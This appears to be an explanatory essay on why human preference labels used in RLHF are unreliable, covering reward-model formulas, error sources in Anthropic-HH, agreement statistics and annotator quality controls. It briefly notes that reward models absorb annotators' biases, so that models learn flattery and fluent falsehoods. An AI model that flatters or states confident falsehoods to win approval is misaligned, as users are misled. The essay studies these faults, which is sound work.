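# Fixing unreliable human feedback: which remedy suits which source of error

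## Preference labels and six reasons they are unreliable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce responses that people prefer. Nobody can write a formula that separates good answers from bad ones for every question a chatbot might be asked, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Developers of language models therefore pay people, called annotators, to make many such comparisons, and then adjust the model towards the kind of response they prefer.

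Many of these comparisons are a poor guide to which response is better. Annotators make mistakes. Sometimes the best answer depends on facts about the user that they don't have, and sometimes both responses are bad. Two careful annotators may also want different things from a response. It matters which of these sources of unreliability is present, because a second opinion will often catch a mistake but does little when neither response is acceptable.

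RLHF is now one of several stages in training an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and notes that AI models now supply many of the comparisons that people once made. Lambert also says that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that a smaller contract to collect it costs about half a million dollars.

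### From a comparison to a training signal

The unit of data is the preference pair, a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A well-known public collection of such pairs is Anthropic-HH ("helpful and harmless"), from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the collection was built. Annotators from online work platforms held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn the annotator saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. About 118,000 comparisons concern helpfulness. In about 44,000 others, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response, so training treats the other one as better. Anthropic gave annotators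 little guidance on what "helpful" or "harmful" meant and largely left them to their own intuitions.

In a forced choice, an annotator must pick one of two responses. Real interfaces often allow slightly more detailed answers. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, meaning that the two responses are about equally good, and an eight-point scale, whose even number of steps rules out a tie. Most of that detail is lost before training. Bai and colleagues let annotators say how strongly they preferred a response, but discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally as simple wins and losses. The resulting data show which response won, but not whether it was excellent or merely the less bad of two failures.

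The next step turns wins and losses into numbers. Developers train a reward model, usually a language model with a modified output, to give any response a single score that predicts human judgment. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. *The History and Risks* of the method go back a long way: *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces the formula to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, and the habit of asking for pairwise choices to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. If responses A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

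$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the difference is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one, even when the surprising label is a mistake.

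The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of −7 and −8, so a reward model trained on such pairs has no direct way to learn that both responses to a prompt were unacceptable. The formula also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A should beat C by 4, or 98% of the time, but Bai and colleagues expected the real margin to be smaller. The formula can still work well. Their reward models trained on helpfulness data alone predicted annotators' choices with nearly the right probabilities, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

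In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a similar effect without a separate reward model. It scores each response by how much more probable the model in training makes it than a frozen earlier copy does, and puts these scores into the same Bradley-Terry formula. Both methods learn from the same preference labels, so faults in the labels affect both.

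### Errors that average out and errors that the model learns

How much a wrong label matters depends on whether it is wrong at random. Suppose that 80% of annotators, when they pay attention, prefer response A to response B, and that all of them hit the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the pair. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. Any single label may be wrong, but over thousands of similar pairs the share settles near 74%, so most labels still favour A. The errors do shrink the score gap that fits the labels from 1.39 to 1.05. The reward model therefore ranks the responses correctly but with too little confidence, and it needs more data to learn the ranking.

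Collecting more labels does not correct systematic error. Suppose response B contains a confident falsehood that few annotators check, so 70% of them prefer it to response A, which is true but duller. More labels make matters worse by tightening the reward model's estimate around a score gap of 0.85 in B's favour. Reinforcement learning then rewards the language model for writing more like B.

Anthropic-HH shows signs of both. When Bai and colleagues had Anthropic researchers judge about 320 of the comparisons, the researchers agreed with the original annotators only about 63% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. Kappa, the usual measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.26, which is low. Yet the largest reward model trained on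 these annotators' labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. We would expect this if pooling many labels had cancelled some of the noise, though the difference was small and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor.

Pooling did not correct errors that the annotators shared. Despite instructions saying that lying isn't helpful, they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. In a separate test, the reward models scored a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that got the number of electors wrong much higher than an admission of ignorance that suggested a web search. This evidence is only suggestive, because researchers had written both responses by hand and the reward models had been trained only on machine-written text. Lambert lists other shared biases that pass from annotators into models, including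 preferences for flattery, length and certain kinds of formatting. The length and formatting biases are the easier ones to detect and correct.

The same situation can produce either kind of error. An annotator faced with two useless answers may choose at random, which adds noise, or choose the one with smoother prose, which teaches the model to write smoothly.

### Six sources in the Anthropic-HH dataset

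An agreement rate of 63% doesn't show why people disagree. Yeh, Wang and colleagues tried to find out by reading the pairs, in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In a first version, posted in October 2024, they also used the findings to clean the dataset.

Yeh and colleagues sorted the pairs in Anthropic-HH into four groups by how many of eight existing reward models agreed with the original label. They drew 40 pairs from each group, 160 in all. Three new annotators judged every pair, producing 480 labels, and explained their choices in writing. The annotators could choose the first response, choose the second, mark both as good, or mark both as bad. From the labels and explanations, the researchers identified six sources of unreliability.

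The simplest reason is mislabelling, where the rejected response was clearly the better one. In one example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked what else the assistant would recommend. The chosen response offered to design a custom board game, and the rejected one suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together.

Other labels are unreliable because the request is subjective and the context is missing. For example, a user asked for more places to visit in San Diego. One response suggested Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggested shopping and craft beer. An annotator who doesn't know the user can only report their own taste.

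Annotators may also judge responses by different criteria, such as accuracy or brevity. For example, one user wanted a program to read e-books aloud. The chosen response asked about budget and file format, while the rejected one immediately named a program. The questions might lead to a more precise recommendation, but the direct answer saves the user a step.

People who share a criterion can still differ in their thresholds, meaning how good or bad a response must be before they give it a certain label. For example, annotators judged two responses to a question about when Black Friday sales begin. One response said that it depends on the business, and the other said that sales generally don't start until November. Both are correct but not very useful. Lenient annotators marked both as good, while strict annotators marked both as bad.

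The remaining two sources of error are in the responses. Sometimes both responses contain harmful suggestions. For example, a user planning to rob a neighbour's house asked whether to go late at night, and both responses discussed the timing. Sometimes both contain misinformation or miss the point, as when a user asked what was wrong with Netflix and got two sets of false complaints. Yeh and colleagues argue that the original annotators couldn't say "both are bad" and had to choose at random or by some trivial detail. This is slightly too strong for Anthropic-HH, since Bai and colleagues had discarded the weakest preferences and some of the random choices with them. Their filter would still have kept a pair of bad responses if the annotator clearly preferred one.

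Anthropic's way of collecting the data probably made harmful pairs common. In the conversations meant to provoke the model, annotators picked the more harmful response and the dialogue continued from it, so by the later turns the model was often already cooperating. In the burglary conversation, an earlier reply had explained how to pick the lock with a paperclip.

### How common each source is

Yeh and colleagues counted the sources separately in three slices of their sample. One slice holds pairs where all eight reward models contradicted the original label and the majority of the three annotators did so too. Mislabelling accounts for 64% of the cases there. The other two slices are the pairs on which the annotators disagreed with one another and the pairs for which they agreed that both responses were bad:

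| Source of unreliability | Annotators disagreed | Annotators agreed that both were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective request, missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 4% | 36% |

Each of these percentages is a share of the cases in its own slice, and the slices differ in size and in how the pairs got there, so the figures can't be read as a ranking of what goes wrong in preference data, with mislabelling at the top. The sample also deliberately over-represents pairs that no reward model supported, which make up a quarter of the 160 but only 7.11% of Anthropic-HH. Even if the annotators had sided against the label in every one of those pairs, mislabelling at 64% would come to about 4.6% of the whole dataset. Mislabelled pairs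 among the other 93% would add to that, but the 64% can't be used to estimate how many there are.

The choice of slice also partly determines which sources of error can appear in it. When a label is clearly mistaken, fresh readers tend to agree with each other and against the label, so clear mistakes are rare among pairs on which those readers disagree. When everyone has marked both responses as bad, nobody has applied a different threshold, so the share of cases attributed to differing thresholds is zero almost by definition.

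Some of the 37% attributed to thresholds, the largest figure in the middle column, is disagreement that the new answer options revealed, and it need not have corrupted the original labels. In the Black Friday example, the strict and lenient annotators disagree about whether to call the pair good or bad, not about which response is better. Only the four-option format let them express that disagreement, and under a forced choice both groups might well have picked the same response. Thresholds could still have affected the original labels, for instance by changing how strong a preference an annotator reported and hence whether the pair passed the filter. Yeh and colleagues also suggest that thresholds make choices look arbitrary when the responses barely differ.

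The sample is also small. The group that no reward model supported supplied 40 pairs, so the 64% describes at most 25 mislabelled pairs. Even if the slice included all 40, sampling error would leave a range of roughly 49% to 79%.

The counts depend on the researchers' judgements about which cause applied, and several of the published examples could be classified differently. In the e-book conversation, the user had just said that the books were in epub format, so the response that asked about the format had overlooked the answer. That pair was classed as a clash of criteria but could as easily be called mislabelled. The examples of mislabelling include a question about organising a funeral for a friend's relative, where the chosen response said to contact a funeral service and the rejected one advised respecting the friend's wishes. An annotator who wanted a short practical answer might defend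 the original label.

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the shares carry over to other datasets. The responses in Anthropic-HH come from 2022 models that would help plan a burglary and fail to follow a simple joke. Pairs from current models should contain fewer such failures and more differences that are hard to see. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a pair scored highly. None of the six sources covers annotators who read attentively but cannot tell that a technical answer is wrong. A study of this design would tend to miss such cases because the three new annotators may overlook the same error.

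The list is more useful for identifying causes of unreliability than for measuring them. Based on it, Yeh and colleagues hypothesize that each source "may require a unique mitigation strategy", with remedies ranging from better data collection methods to more rigorous annotator training.

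## How to tell which source is at work

Suppose that two annotators agree on 70 out of 100 preference pairs. The agreement rate alone doesn't reveal why they disagreed on the other 30, because very different situations can produce it:

- Slips: both annotators prefer the same response in every pair, but each presses the wrong button 18% of the time.
- Clashing criteria: neither makes mistakes, but one values brevity and the other detail, and these qualities favour different responses in 30 of the pairs.
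- Coin tosses: both annotators see the same clear winner in 40 pairs, but in the other 60 both responses are bad and each annotator picks at random.

Each situation calls for a different fix.

Kappa doesn't reveal the cause either. The agreement to expect by chance also isn't always 50%, as it was for Anthropic-HH, but depends on how often each annotator gives each answer. Suppose the 100 judgments come out like this:

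| | Annotator 2 picks A | Annotator 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Annotator 1 picks B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the annotators chose independently at these rates, both would pick A in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and both would pick B in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so chance alone would give 50% agreement. The observed rate is 70%, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

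A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two annotators and missing labels.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One approved all of them and the other approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. Reporting the raw agreement rate next to kappa is safer.

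### Several annotators on one pair

With ten annotators per pair instead of two, the three situations start to differ in who disagrees with whom, and on which pairs. Slips typically produce an eight-to-two split on every pair. The clash over brevity leaves 70 pairs unanimous and splits the other 30, with the same people on the same side each time. Coin tosses leave 40 pairs unanimous and split the other 60 near the middle, with people changing sides from one pair to the next.

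Sometimes agreement depends more on who the annotators are than on the material. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Under the same guidelines, agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, mostly because different people had worked on them.

Annotators with different thresholds use a label at different rates. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on 62% of items, but agreement fell to 39% in the next round, which included a newcomer. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning annotators. This gap suggests that the newcomer had a lower threshold, though they may also have had a different idea of what stigma is.

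Ties can have the same effect in comparisons. Five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026). In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how much better one answer has to be to win.

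Collecting more opinions doesn't show whether a lone dissenter made a mistake or holds a minority view. If everyone believes the same confidently stated falsehood, they will agree, and the feedback on that pair will look perfectly reliable.

### The same pair shown again

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, lasting differences between annotators, and variation within one annotator from one occasion to the next. To measure variation within a person, a team has to ask the same person the same question twice. An annotator with an 18% slip rate would give the same answer twice on only 70% of pairs. Annotators who disagree about brevity would each repeat their own answers every time. The coin-tossers would repeat their answers on the 40 clear pairs and on about half of the rest.

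People often contradict their own earlier judgments. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement, cite a finding that annotators did so about 25% of the time across four language tasks. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where their original preference was slight. Some of the mismatches may not be reversals, because the scale included "about the same". In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), one person's ratings on two occasions correlated at 0.788, while different people's ratings correlated at 0.63 to 0.68. Some of the disagreement between people therefore comes from individuals being inconsistent.

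Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use repeats to check whether annotators have a preference at all. Their position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguishes four kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion on the question. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may differ next time. A measurement artifact comes from the task, for example when the annotator misunderstands the scale or reads carelessly. A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, although it may still waver.

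Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. In 136 of 683 near-identical cases scored twice by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four were artifacts, including scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that repeated the prompt, and one was a genuine but unsettled preference.

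The 57% comes from a small sample chosen for its inconsistency, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it's unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. The matching also didn't account for the earlier conversation. One annotator scored the same reply to a thank-you message 100 and 50, which would make sense if the advice before it had been better one time than the other.

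Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the cause identified for inconsistent ones depends on the standard they are compared with. Chew and colleagues analysed data from *VariErr NLI* (2024), in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and reviewed the labels two months later. When the standard was the consensus label, errors varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between rounds. When the standard was each annotator's own later verdict, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 between items). The 1.19 is a rough estimate because there were only four annotators.

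### Reworded prompts and swapped responses

If rewording a prompt changes an annotator's judgment even though the request stays the same, the annotator was probably reacting to how the prompt sounded, which points to a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They treated the prompts within each of three pairs as equivalent. Of the 281 pairs of ratings on these prompts, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

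The evidence comes from only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher judged them equivalent. In a pair about reverse-engineering an app, only one version specifies "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". That difference could affect the ratings, because elsewhere in the same analysis a stated safety purpose counts as a reason for a lower harm rating. PluriHarms also contains no exact repeats, so some of the 16.7% may be inconsistency that would have appeared without any rewording. A better test would give annotators both exact and reworded repeats and compare the rates of inconsistency.

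Swapping the positions of the responses can reveal another habit, choosing by position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason. An annotator with a similar habit might pick the left response in both orders. Random slips can produce the same result, but they favour left and right equally often, so a position habit shows up as an excess on one side. Such a habit suggests careless reading or a preference too weak to outweigh the layout, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

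An annotator who calls every pair a tie will look perfectly consistent when the order is swapped, so *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates four outcomes: the same winner in both orders, a tie in both, a complete reversal, and a tie in one order only. The study concerns AI judges, whose verdicts flipped in 24% to 53% of forced choices, but the scoring works equally well for people.

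Combining the repeat and order tests saves money. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. But reversing every repeat makes it harder to separate order effects from ordinary inconsistency, so it helps to keep half of the repeats in their original order.

### Could it all be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and because it varies with wording and content. If inattention were the main cause, ordinary quality control would remove most of the problem.

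This is plausible, but the paper gives no separate figures for the annotators who passed the checks. Inattention could also vary with content, since a bored annotator might click through a greeting but read a question about reactor safety carefully. Distinguishing inattention from having no opinion matters because an attentive person with no opinion needs a way to say so, not more attention checks.

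Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out inconsistent annotators. For each annotator and each theme in PluriHarms, such as privacy or self-harm, they compared the variance of the annotator's ratings on that theme with the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing them flipped the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

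The flips show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new labels are better. Prompts on one theme differ in severity, so an annotator who separates mild requests from serious ones can score worse on this measure than one who reacts only to the topic. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also changed it on 11. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many flips to expect from any change of panel. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering annotators by consistency improves a reward model, which they describe as an open question.

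### Written reasons

Two annotators can each pass every consistency test even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean reassuring. Asking annotators to give written reasons can expose the difference. It can also reveal missing context, for instance when one annotator assumes the user is a beginner and another assumes the user is an expert.

Reasons are more informative when people review them later. In *VariErr NLI*, annotators explained their labels and, two months later, judged the pooled explanations without being told who had written them. They found errors in their own labels on 188 of the 500 items (37.6%), and their colleagues rejected labels on 258 (51.6%). A label that its author later rejects was probably a mistake. If the author stands by a label and colleagues find the explanation sensible, the disagreement is more likely to be real.

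People don't always know why they chose something, though. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of responses from Anthropic-HH and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the response the participant had not chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that associated the planet Venus with Lucifer, then praised the accuracy of a substitute that called Lucifer a planet.

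The experiment shows that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they never made. It doesn't show that participants' original choices were arbitrary, because the swap happened after they chose, when they could no longer see both responses. If annotators can still see both responses, asking them to quote the passage that decided their choice should make their reasons easier to check.

### Ten causes of disagreement

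Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two larger datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even excluding ties and slight preferences. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near-agreement was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

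The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
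| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual taste rather than mistakes. Over 75% of the disagreements they examined involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request.

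The evidence for ruling out annotator mistakes is weak. The list's "errors in a response" category refers to false or broken text, and no category covers an annotator's slip. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a sensible reason for a label will usually find one, even if the label was accidental. Repeated judgments would have helped to determine whether labels were mistakes, but the analysis didn't include any.

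The findings about reward models hold whatever causes the disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined scores rated the two responses an average of 1.57 apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and some strongly preferred the other. Training a language model on these scores would push it towards one side of a dispute nearly as strongly as towards a response that everyone liked. AI judges have a similar problem. One named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

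Zhang and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In their main version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ. These determine a bell curve for the difference between two responses' scores. The area between −0.5 and 0.5 represents ties, the area from 0.5 to 1.5 represents slight preferences for one response, and the area above 1.5 represents strong ones, with negative values for the other response. Training makes these areas match the shares of annotators who gave each answer. A pair is likely to be contested when the averages are close and the spreads are wide, so that

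$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

is low, where λ is a weight that the researchers tuned on separate data.

The test was how often such a measure would rank a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than one people agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and 0.482. The model predicted which response people preferred just as well as the Bradley-Terry models did. A version that predicts the distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

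These figures are too low to rely on the models' verdicts on single pairs, but the models can help find examples for people to inspect. The researchers read the 50 prompts that the 1-to-5 version ranked as most divisive in WildBench, a test set of real user requests. They found 21 clashes between complying and refusing and 8 underspecified tasks.

Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement by where they arise. Data factors include ambiguous or incomplete text. Task factors include the instructions, answer options, interface and working conditions. Annotator factors include people's values, backgrounds and mistakes. Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic causes, which a model can learn, from random ones.

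The ten causes in *Diverging Preferences* are nearly all data factors or matters of taste. None is a task factor, since pairs that are already labeled don't show how annotators would have responded to other instructions or answer options. Yet the task can create unreliable labels, as when a forced choice makes people rank two unacceptable responses. Xu and Jurgens add that the factors interact, and the same text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another. The most direct test of whether the task is at fault is to change it and see whether the disagreement goes away.

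### A pilot before choosing a fix

A team can combine these tests in a pilot of about 950 judgments:

1. Draw 150 pairs at random from the real work and have five annotators judge each one. Besides the two responses, offer "about equal", "both unacceptable" and "cannot judge". Ask annotators to quote the passage that decided their choice.
2. At least 20 items later, and preferably on another day, show each annotator 30 of the pairs again, half of them with the responses swapped. Add ten more with the prompt reworded.
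3. Have a specialist check 30 pairs on which all five annotators agreed.
4. Have the same annotators judge some of the disputed pairs again with changed instructions or added context, and see whether they now agree.

The minimum gap of 20 items comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. At their example price of $0.50 per judgment, the first two steps would cost $475. Thirty repeats are enough to spot a very erratic annotator but not to rank the others, because an observed consistency of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

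| Pattern in the results | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Annotators contradict themselves on all kinds of pairs | Slips or inattention |
| They contradict themselves mainly on certain pairs, often answering "about equal" or "cannot judge" | No real preference |
| Each is consistent, but their reasons name different qualities | Different criteria |
| Each is consistent, but their reasons assume different things about the user | Missing context |
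| They rarely pick opposite winners but differ in how often they answer "about equal" or "both unacceptable" | Different thresholds |
| Most answer "both unacceptable" | Two bad responses |
| All agree, but the specialist finds them wrong | Text too hard to check |

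## Preventing and catching annotator mistakes

Slips and inattention both lead to wrong labels, even on pairs with a clear answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe low effort with a simple model: an annotator treats a fraction θ of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Half of the coin tosses come out right by luck, so on pairs with a clear answer the rate of wrong labels is

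$$e = \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

An annotator who reads 60% of the pairs therefore gets 20% of the labels wrong. The model leaves out lazy habits, such as always picking the longer response, which cause systematic rather than random errors.

### Entry tests

An entry test screens people before they label anything. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators for HelpSteer, NVIDIA's preference dataset, had to take a training course and complete trial assignments, and only those who passed could join.

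Weak screening can be expensive. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to disregard 23 of the 41 crowdworkers but still pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were right 80.8% of the time, more often than the crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English. Asking people whether they are experts is evidently no substitute for testing them. A test that kept the 23 out could have saved up to $52 per 100 usable examples, minus the cost of running it.

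### Gold questions

Some annotators pass an entry test and then stop trying. Gold questions, which are test items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work, can catch them.

Careless annotators are hard to detect in preference data because many pairs have no known answer. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer response A. Two careful people will then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so an annotator who reads everything will match an expert's label only slightly more often than one who picks at random (50%). If 95% of careful people prefer A, two of them will agree 90.5% of the time, and random answers are much easier to detect.

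Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that gold questions need near-certain answers and should look like the rest of the work. They find candidates with an existing reward model, picking the pairs whose predicted preference is furthest from 50%. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's prediction matched the human label on over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Some doubtful pairs remain, so they suggest that experts check the shortlist.

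They then compared these gold questions with a common survey check, an item that tells the annotator which answer to give ("Please select the first option"). Ninety annotators from the work platform Prolific took part. For each type of check, the researchers took the people who got every check right and those who missed at least one, and compared their accuracy on ordinary pairs. The difference was larger with the gold questions, so these were better at separating good annotators from poor ones. The comparison doesn't show that gold questions make anyone work harder.

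A handful of gold questions isn't enough to catch people who are careless only some of the time. The table shows how often three annotators would pass two tests:

| Accuracy on gold questions | Gets at least 8 of 10 right | Gets at least 43 of 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (careful) | 99% | 99.7% |
| 75% (guesses on half) | 53% | 5% |
| 50% (guesses on all) | 5% | almost never |

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, and warn that annotators can exploit a set that is too small. Even a large set mostly tests attention, because gold questions are easy by design. Someone can pass them all and still miss a subtle error in a technical answer. Choosing gold questions with a reward model that gives long answers higher scores may also penalise annotators who dislike padding.

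### Pay, time limits and fatigue

A company can pay a bonus to annotators who do well on gold questions. If the bonus is pass-or-fail, however, annotators who want to save effort will do just enough to pass. With more gold questions, the company learns more about each annotator, but annotators can also reduce their effort further with little risk of falling below the pass mark.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how much the company loses because it can't see exactly how carefully annotators work. With *n* checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a pass-or-fail bonus, and to 1/*n* when pay rises steadily with measured quality. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the loss to a quarter when pay rises with quality, but only to a little under half with a pass-or-fail bonus. These are theorems about annotators who weigh pay against effort, so they don't measure how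 much a real bonus improves labels.

Minimum time limits can catch the most obvious cases of annotators not reading the full text. In HelpSteer3-Preference, an average conversation with its two responses is about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. An annotator who submits a label after 20 seconds can't have read it all, though they may have spotted a decisive error early. The minimum time should depend on the length of the text. A slow answer is weak evidence of careful reading because the annotator may have left the window open.

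In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed annotators two responses per prompt, instead of the four used in the original HelpSteer, to reduce mental load. They also clarified the guidelines, had people review each annotation at least twice, removed annotators they didn't trust, and kept only the three ratings per response that agreed best. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706, then to 0.791 after they dropped another tenth of the samples. In total, they discarded about half of all annotations. The figures combine the effects of many changes, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of entry tests, pay, time limits or rest. A team could measure fatigue directly by spreading gold questions through each session and comparing accuracy at the start and the end.

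### Annotators who pass the work to a chatbot

An annotator can also save effort by asking a chatbot. Most evidence of how common this is comes from tasks with written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. The share was 60% among those with over five years' experience, which may mean that less experienced researchers overlook such answers.

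Those figures are for researchers. In a 2025 study of workers cited by Velutharambath and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. Some users presumably didn't admit it. Even in the survey of researchers, nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

Of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use, 28 cited a style that sounded like AI and 28 cited unusually fast completion. Only five used automated detectors, which do much worse on text that has been paraphrased or written jointly by a person and a model. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in this setting.

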